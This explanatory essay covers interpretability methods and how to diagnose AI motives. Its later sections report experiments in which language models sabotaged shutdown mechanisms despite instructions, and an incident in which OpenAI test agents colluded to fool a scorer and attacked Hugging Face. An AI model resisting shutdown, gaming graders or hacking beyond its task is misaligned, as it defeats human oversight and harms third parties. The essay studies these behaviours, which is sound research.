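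Removing a minor contributor can also make it look like the main one. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to please reward models, the automated judges that score answers during training. These judges supposedly had a bias in favour of chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the judges' biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and several paths that did not involve them contributed more. But suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that pleasing the judges was the main reason for the original answer.

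Another difficulty is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025. Williams and colleagues list the Méloux paper among the field's significant critiques. But explanations can differ without being incompatible. Williams and colleagues note that a biologist can describe a neuron as firing or describe the channels that open and close in its membrane, and both descriptions can be correct.

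Some differences are harder to reconcile. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model has to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to ...". Their usual method produces a graph that represents Copenhagen with features in the first layer. An alternative method, which imitates each layer separately, produces a graph with a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activates the next. The second graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the first leaves out. The first graph is easier to read, but it gets the causal structure wrong if the reinforcement really happens in the model.

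Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the faithfulness of an explanation is well defined. If they are right, researchers who dispute which explanation is more faithful are disagreeing about a fact, and a preference for the tidier diagram doesn't settle it. Ameisen and colleagues measure one kind of faithfulness by making the same change in the original model and in its imitation, then comparing the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This suggests that the graphs are more reliable about a feature's immediate effects than about its distant ones. Even with a clear definition of faithfulness, two explanations could do equally well on every test anyone has run, so researchers may not be able to find a single best one.

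An incomplete explanation can still predict a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. Someone who knew only about the path through Texas could still predict that replacing the Texas features with California features would change the answer to Sacramento. When the researchers made that replacement, the model answered Sacramento.

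The account of the default to decline was useful in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues knew it was incomplete, because some of their interventions on the Jordan and Batkin questions had failed. But it led them to look for known-answer features in the Karpathy question, where the model's reply had given no sign that anything was wrong.

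## A neural network described by reasons for and against each answer

An attribution graph covers one prompt at a time. Hornischer and Leitgeb propose a method that works across many inputs in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025). The method treats each neuron, or unit of the network, as a reason for or against any statement about the input. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, they calculate that one neuron is a reason of strength 2.36 for the statement that the image shows a 3.

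### Reasons that shift probabilities

The method uses a theory of reasons for belief that Leitgeb developed separately. The theory distinguishes direct reasons from doxastic reasons, which depend on what you already believe. Black clouds are a direct reason to expect rain. If you believe that tonight's party depends on the weather, they are also a doxastic reason to think it will be cancelled.

The theory starts with a list of possible situations, each with a probability. A reason gives every situation a number. To take the reason into account, we multiply each situation's probability by e raised to its number, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A statement's probability is the total for the situations in which it is true, and the reason's strength depends on how much the odds of the statement change:

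strength = ½ ln(new odds ÷ old odds)

A positive strength means the statement became more probable. About a tenth of the digit images show a 3, so the old odds of a 3 are 1 to 9. A strength of 2.36 multiplies them by e to the power of 4.72, or about 112. The new odds are about 12.5 to 1, so the probability of a 3 rises from 10% to 93%.

### From a neuron's activity to a reason

The digit network was a version of LeNet, a classic design for recognising images. The researchers trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it identified more than 99% of new images correctly. Their situations were 1,024 test images with the correct labels, and they recorded how active each neuron was for each image. A neuron's 1,024 activity levels are its reason vector, so the method does not require training a second system to find features.

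An invented example with four images shows how this works. The number in brackets is e raised to the neuron's activity, rounded.

| Image | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 (9) | 0 (1) | 2.2 (9) |
| 7 | 0 (1) | 2.2 (9) | 2.2 (9) |
| 2 | 1.4 (4) | 1.4 (4) | 2.8 (16) |
| 8 | 1.4 (4) | 1.4 (4) | 2.8 (16) |

Each image starts with a probability of 25%. The bracketed numbers for the first neuron add up to 18, so the 3's probability rises to 9/18, or 50%, and the 7's falls to 1/18, or 6%. The neuron counts for "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 0.5, for "the number is odd" with 0.1, and against "the image shows a 7" with −0.9. The neuron's vector therefore gives a strength for every statement about the images, so one neuron can count for several statements at once.

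In the theory, a positive entry in the vector counts for that situation being the actual one and a negative entry counts against it. But only the differences between entries affect the probabilities, so a situation with a positive entry can still become less probable. For example, the first neuron has an entry of 1.4 for the 2, yet the probability of the 2 falls from 25% to 22% because the 3 gains more.

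In LeNet, the strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. Each of the ten output neurons counted strongly for its own digit and against the others. When the researchers trained the same design from different random starting points, different neurons inside the network counted for the digit 3.

### Changing the neurons

If these strengths describe how the network works, changing the right neurons should change its answer in a predictable way. Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on a late layer of 128 neurons. They took images of a given digit and found the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit. They then reset each one to its average activity minus three times its current activity, which pushed it in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time.

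Almost any large disruption might do that. In a harder test, the researchers tried to make the network read an image as a particular wrong digit by changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that digit. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. A network picking at random among the nine wrong digits would reach the target about 11% of the time, so the strengths seem to identify neurons that matter for particular digits. The evidence would be better if the researchers had also reported what happens when they change 20 neurons chosen at random.

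### Good reasons and good results

The researchers also wanted to know whether the network's reasons match those in the data. They argued that, if so, images with the same label should produce similar patterns of activity. When they plotted 4,096 test images by activity in the late layer, the images formed a separate cluster for each digit. Plotting them by activity in the first layer after the input did not produce such clusters.

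But we would expect these clusters from any network that reads digits so accurately. Suppose every 7 in the collection had been written with a thicker pen. A network that recognised 7s only by the thickness of the line would also group them together. The clusters show that the network separates the digits, but not that it has good reasons for doing so.

Training on reason strengths gave more informative results. The researchers trained one network to make each output neuron count strongly for its own digit, as well as to answer correctly. They trained an identical copy only to answer correctly. The two were equally accurate on ordinary images, at 99.12% and 99.11%. Then the researchers attacked both by adding small changes to the images, calculated to cause mistakes:

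| Size of the changes | Accuracy with training on reasons | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 44.6% | 27.1% |

Training on reasons also raised the success rate on the harder intervention test to between 60% and 80% for all digits. A second training method improved the reasons further by pushing each output neuron's vector towards an ideal one, with 1 for every image of its digit and −1 for every other image. The success rate on the harder test rose well above 90% for every digit except 2, and the clusters became clearer. But this network was no better at resisting attacks, so improving a network's reasons, as the paper measures them, is not enough to make it robust. The researchers tried only one kind of attack and call for tests with others.

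The evidence on fairness is weaker. The researchers used 22,268 entries from 2018 census data for Alabama to train networks to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They penalised one network if its output counted more strongly for a high income within one sex than within the other. With a threshold of $25,000, the network became fairer by this measure, as it had been trained to do, and performed as well as before. With a threshold of $50,000, it did better on disparate impact, a standard measure that compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction. But both networks already had perfect scores on the measure used in training, so it isn't clear why the training helped.

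### A small language model

The only language model in the paper is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers gave it 1,024 sentences from film reviews and looked for the neurons that counted most strongly for a positive or a negative opinion. It then classified 91.2% of 500 other sentences correctly.

When the model had correctly called a sentence positive, researchers reversed the five neurons in the last layer that counted most strongly for "positive" and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their average activity. This changed the answer to "negative" in 97.9% of cases. The same procedure changed correct "negative" answers to "positive" in 98.6% of cases.

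These are large effects from ten of the layer's 896 neurons, though again the paper gives no comparison with randomly chosen ones. The researchers also steered the model's answers to a question about the film *Titanic*. The positive answer they print is enthusiastic and the negative one is vague and rambling, although a sentiment-scoring program rated the negatively steered answers as more negative over 100 attempts. Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge they still need to try larger models and harder tasks. Telling praise from criticism is also much simpler than deciding how to be both kind and accurate about a poor cake.

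### How the reasons add up

Davidson knew of no general formula for what several considerations, such as a falling barometer and a red sky, support together. Leitgeb's theory has a formula, which is to add the vectors. This is possible because a vector contains more information than a single frequency or strength, with an entry for every situation, including evenings with both signs.

Two neurons that each support an answer can together count against it. In the table of four images, each neuron by itself raises the probability that the number is odd from 50% to 56%, but together they lower it to 36%. This happens because the first neuron's support for "odd" comes entirely from the 3 and the second's entirely from the 7, while both give moderate support to the 2 and the 8. The second neuron counts for "odd" with a strength of 0.1 on its own, but against it with a strength of −0.4 once we have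 taken the first neuron into account.

So the theory can represent a reason whose weight depends on the other reasons, as holists say the weights of heat and rain do. It simply adds the reasons' vectors, even though their strengths for a given statement generally do not add up. This may help with an objection to models that add up weights. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that such a model can accommodate cases where either of two factors is enough, or cases where both are needed, but not both kinds of case. Leitgeb, in *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, claims that his theory avoids the problems critics have found in adding reasons.

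However, he states the rule only for reasons that do not overlap, presumably to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two forecasts based on the same weather station should count for less than two independent ones. The neural network paper adds the vectors of whole groups of neurons without checking for overlap, though several neurons may well respond to the same pen stroke.

The sum also differs from what the network does, because it ignores the strengths of the connections between neurons. Suppose two neurons have identical vectors, but one is connected to a later neuron with a strength of 1 and the other with −1. Their effects on the later neuron cancel out, yet adding their vectors doubles them. An observer can learn from the sum what the neurons' activity is evidence for, but not how the network reached its answer, which attribution graphs at least try to reconstruct. Hornischer and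 Leitgeb leave open whether the connections between vectors could yield a network of reasons that people can understand.

The strengths also do not explain any particular answer. The figure of 2.36 summarises a neuron's activity over 1,024 images, and the neuron may have been barely active when the network processed one of the 3s. Its entry for that image would then be low, but would not show whether something had suppressed the neuron, as Claude's known-answer features suppressed Claude's tendency to decline.

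The theory is also explicitly about reasons for belief, whereas Davidson's complaint was about reasons for action. Better evidence can settle which digit an image shows. But the man in Aquinas's example already knows that the act is unlawful and would be pleasant, and more evidence for either would not settle which reason should prevail.

### Beliefs and goals

Davidson held that explaining an action requires a desire as well as a belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks we need explanations of this kind for AI systems too. He wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system with active concepts for killing and for humans could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if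 researchers know the whole proposition, the system could hold it as a goal, a belief or only a supposition.

Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. His example for a chess program runs roughly as follows:

1. Goal: to win the game.
2. Judgement, with 80% confidence: moving the queen to a certain square will win.
3. Goal: to make that move.
4. Action: the move.

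This is close to a practical syllogism with a probability added, and like the syllogism, it doesn't show whether the program considered a safer move. Chalmers also proposes "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in producing it. That could show several reasons for one decision, but comparing competing goals would also require knowing how strong each goal was. Chalmers does allow for a numerical version of desire.

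Hornischer and Leitgeb present their method as a first step in this programme. It provides propositions and their strengths but doesn't identify goals. Chalmers finds that probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a proposition from a network's activity, require researchers to choose the propositions in advance and know when they are true. Hornischer and Leitgeb's method has the same limitation.

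Chalmers does not think the programme depends on AI systems having minds. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70, and he is willing to count such states as attitudes in a broader sense.

### Are these descriptions too fragile?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of matching internal states to everyday psychological categories are too fragile. In one case they cite, a probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true failed on negated sentences. In another, researchers studying a model that played the board game Othello got very different results when they described the board's squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A probe for truth might also be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as whether experts widely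 believe the statement.

This last worry applies to reason vectors, because the theory identifies a statement with the set of situations in which it is true. Suppose the positive reviews in a sample are exactly the ones that praise the actors. Then the method treats "this review is positive" and "this review praises the actors" as the same statement, and every neuron counts equally for both. More varied reviews would separate these two statements, but others might still be true of exactly the same reviews.

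Friedman and Duede also discuss a model writing a rhyme. It had apparently settled on one final word, yet an alternative kept influencing the line. *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?*, by the philosopher Williams, takes this as a sign that the model's plan lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B and let it affect how they carry out plan A. The internal evidence alone does not show whether the model was uncommitted or had committed to one word while keeping another in reserve.

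They recommend starting with behaviour and observing it across many contexts, with different prompts, tools and earlier conversation. Geng and colleagues asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Without looking inside the models, the researchers found that both the stated views and the choices shifted significantly after the models had debated such questions or read about them.

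Davidson had a similar starting point. Chalmers recounts that in 1973 Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. The philosopher David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person, and Chalmers prefers Lewis's approach because it leaves room for evidence from inside the system. Behaviour alone could not show, for example, that the avocado shopper never thought of yoghurt. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms may produce important results, but deny that it provides the largest part of the explanation.

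Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by testing the film-review neurons on sarcastic reviews, which condemn a film in words of praise. A neuron that counts for "positive" should be inactive on these reviews if it responds to the reviewer's opinion, and active if it responds to words of praise.

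## AI agents that resisted shutdown: one motive or several

In 2025, two groups of researchers needed to find out why language models had interfered with an attempt to switch them off. The models were in the middle of a task, so they might have acted to finish it, to keep running, or both. These motives usually go together, so a good test has to separate them. "Motive" here means any consideration that influenced a model's behaviour, whether or not the model wanted anything.

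### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the first experiments. Each model worked through simple maths problems and, partway through, received a notice that its computer would shut down (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*). OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

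The researchers then added an explicit instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all from OpenAI, still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

Many readers took this as evidence of self-preservation. The newsletter Import AI (2025) introduced the first results with the line "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves". That idea is worth taking seriously because a model might learn in training that it has to keep running to achieve anything, or it might imitate the many characters in its training text who fight for their lives.

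When Palisade asked the models to explain themselves, they often gave a different motive, the need to complete the task. But stated reasons are unreliable, and one of the models' explanations failed a simple test. Models often said they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user, and the developer's instructions took priority. So the researchers moved the shutdown instruction into the developer's instructions. If the explanation had been right, the models should have resisted less, but they resisted more.

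### Making the priority clear

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions. The user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown, but a model that shut down could not finish the maths.

They built their own version of the experiment. A model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a notice that the next request would trigger a shutdown, so a model that complied could never submit. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

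| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdowns | 7% |
| Advance warning of a shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

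OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem. Trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure, though a conscientious person might do the same. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

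Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read Gemini's reasoning. In the runs with advance warning, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs in the first version and 89% in the second, it also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers compared its situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume they were supposed to find a way round this. So a third candidate motive is to win what the model takes to be a game.

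The researchers concluded that the experiment gave little evidence of a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Part of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have had nothing to do with motives. Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearer prompt also told it to keep requesting problems.

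### Palisade's further tests

Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Their most emphatic prompt added that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown. One of them, codex-mini, prevented it in 47% of tests despite being told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their set-up and also found them less effective than their own.

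Ambiguity does not easily explain codex-mini's behaviour, since the instructions specified exactly what to do about the unfinished task. A strong tendency to complete tasks, which instructions only partly restrain, explains it better. A commenter on Palisade's report suggested that such a tendency might come from training. Reasoning models learn by solving problems that an automatic grader scores, and they may go on acting as though they were being graded. The commenter rewrote the prompt to resemble a marking scheme, in which a model earned points for the maths unless it received a shutdown notice, in which case it earned points only for shutting down. With this prompt, codex-mini avoided shutdown in 1 of 100 runs, and o3 and o4-mini never did. But the commenter had refined the wording by testing it on codex-mini and o4-mini, and had also cleared up some confusion about how to submit answers.

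Palisade changed the models' instructions in two ways to test for a survival motive. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. It then added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown. Every model tested resisted substantially more. This is the best evidence in the dispute that finishing the maths task was not the only motive, because the warning doesn't make the task any more important.

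It is still weak evidence. Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognised the warning as fiction, and a model playing a part in a story might also respond to higher stakes. When the commenter added a similar warning to the marking-scheme prompt, no model avoided shutdown in more than 2 of 100 runs.

The two groups agreed on more than their public argument suggested. A member of Palisade's team later wrote that the team had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive, and that he and Nanda both attributed it largely to a drive to complete the task. He said Palisade had tried Google DeepMind's instruction about precedence and found that it did not eliminate resistance in every model. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single prompt. There are so many possible prompts that researchers can find one that removes almost any behaviour, but finding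 it doesn't tell them why the behaviour occurred.

### What each change can show

When the model had already submitted its answers, finishing the task was no longer a possible motive for resisting shutdown, but self-preservation still was. If self-preservation had been enough by itself to cause resistance in this set-up, the models should have resisted then too, and they didn't. But a motive too weak to produce an act alone can still make the difference when another is present, as visiting Steve did for Amelie when the fare was high.

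We learn less about motives from clarifying the instructions, because that strengthens the reason against resisting without changing the reasons for it. Even a model that resisted partly to survive would comply if the instruction were strong enough. The commenter thought that an instinct that gives way whenever the task requires death is not really a survival instinct. That seems too strict, since soldiers sometimes obey orders that will probably kill them, and we don't conclude that they had no wish to live.

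The tests could easily miss a mixture of motives. Suppose a model resists if finishing the task and surviving together outweigh the instruction to allow shutdown. In model A, the task has a weight of 5 and survival 0; in model B, the weights are 3 and 2. A warning that the model will never run again doubles the weight of survival.

| Test | Weight of the instruction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
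| Ordinary instruction | 4 | 5, resists | 5, resists |
| Ordinary instruction, task finished | 4 | 0, complies | 2, complies |
| Clearer instruction | 6 | 5, complies | 5, complies |
| Clearer instruction and warning | 6 | 5, complies | 7, resists |
| Very strong instruction and warning | 10 | 5, complies | 7, complies |

Only the fourth test distinguishes between the models. The test in which Google DeepMind threatened to wipe the model is closer to the fifth, because it used an instruction that had already brought compliance to 100%. A mild survival motive could have been present without changing the result of any run. A more sensitive test would start with an instruction that the model obeys about half the time, then vary the threat and the unfinished task separately.

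The weight given to each motive probably differs between models. Only o3 responded to the change from "yourself" to "the machine", and only o4-mini resisted shutdown more when Palisade set the models to reason for longer, doing so over twice as often. Nobody has explained either result. If the weights differ, an average over several models could fail to describe any of them.

### Staying on as a means

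Self-preservation can also be a step towards finishing the task, much as catching a train is a step towards being in London for Kenny's traveller. We can put this as a practical syllogism: the model must submit its maths answers, it can't if the computer shuts down, so it must prevent the shutdown.

A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind post argued that this was the worrying part. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a capable model could decide to avoid shutdown whatever its goal, without any lasting wish to survive. The critic thought the models had recognized this but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that a model which avoids shutdown only to finish its current task is much less dangerous than one with a drive that persists across tasks, because users can tell the first kind that shutdown takes precedence. The critic doubted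 that users could foresee and forbid every harmful step.

The two sides could accept the same explanation of the maths experiment and still disagree about its importance. "It was trying to finish the task" explains why the model resisted in that run. To predict what it would do with another task, we need to know how strong its tendency to finish tasks is compared with its tendency to follow instructions, and whether the balance changes as models become more capable.

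Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations. But it argues that most of Palisade's later results for twelve of the models it tested could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also asks whether such experiments can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be catastrophic.

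Researchers at the University of California have proposed another possible motive. According to Fortune (2026), they found that models sometimes acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. Neither finishing a task nor saving oneself would explain this behavior. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

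### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers can rerun the maths experiment with one sentence changed, but they could not do the same with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

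In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days spent at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. They judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" wanting to understand how the test was scored, rather than wanting to steal answers.

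The events before the attack support this. Many agents knew that their tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. They had already worked out the answers that the test expected, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by other means. OpenAI ran no such check, but because the agents expected one, they spent more than two days before the attack working together on ways to fool the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face hoping that records of other test runs would show how the scoring worked.

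The investigators also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive that appeared in their reasoning:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
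| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since 97 of the 100 agents had the first motive and 89 had the second, at least 86 must have had both. "Primarily" therefore depends on which motive weighed more in agents that mostly had both. The AI analysis classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues consider even this distinction unclear in many cases, since an agent could want the records because they might contain clues about the scorer.

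The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail. The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The labels are based on the agents' written reasoning, and the agents may have left out a motive or misjudged its importance.

Agents that wanted information about the scorer should have lost interest when they didn't find it. One of the main coordinators of the earlier projects did seem to lose interest after others failed to find a link between Hugging Face and the test, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have just run out of time. Overall activity also fell sharply, but a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment for unknown reasons.

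### How the agents differed

An agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack had no clear plan for how it would help. It hoped to find other agents' hidden records, and reasoned that it had a large budget left and could "help broader ecosystem". Some agents joined because another agent had assigned them a role. One refused to take part, calling the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but avoided changes that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, because it thought the ethical risk was too great.

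Helping other agents may have mattered more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task but that would give the others useful information. An act that sacrifices the agent's own score is better evidence of this motive than one that also helps the agent. However, many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. One wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. Another, which had come up with one of these experiments, withdrew minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

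The investigators' judgement about the main motive explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular and what they hoped to find there, but not why they went ahead when many of them had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent gave two reasons for going ahead: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason is about the scorer. If the agent was right about itself, it might have stopped had the task been solvable or the other agents absent, even if it had been just as curious about how the test was scored.

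### Remedies for the wrong motive

Suppose OpenAI took "primarily" to mean "only" and responded by publishing exactly how its tests are scored. The agents would no longer need to break into anything to find out. But 89 of the 100 agents showed an interest in solutions or in records of other runs, which might have been enough to lead many of them to Hugging Face anyway. Removing the impossible tasks would probably do more, since Wijk and colleagues think these tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But removing them would not affect an agent that joined to help others or because it had been given a role. Keeping the agents properly separated would have hindered the attack whatever their motives, though it would not make any agent less inclined to cheat.

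Misdiagnosing the motive in the shutdown experiments carries a similar risk in both directions. If models resist because their instructions conflict, developers can greatly reduce the resistance by stating which instruction comes first. If some models also have a mild survival motive, the clearer instruction may hide it until a user forgets to include it or the stakes are higher. But developers who wrongly diagnosed a survival drive might train models to accept their own end and leave the drive to complete tasks untouched. Such training would have done little to restrain the agents that were willing to wreck their own runs to help the others cheat. Those agents may still have had a survival motive, since ending a run doesn't delete the model, but if so, it didn't stop them.

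To find out which motives were sufficient, investigators would have to rerun the models, changing one condition at a time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, and had already asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In the Hugging Face case, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI deactivated after the attack. Wijk and colleagues could read what those agents had written, but they could not test whether the model would still join in if it had a solvable task or an accurate description of the scorer.
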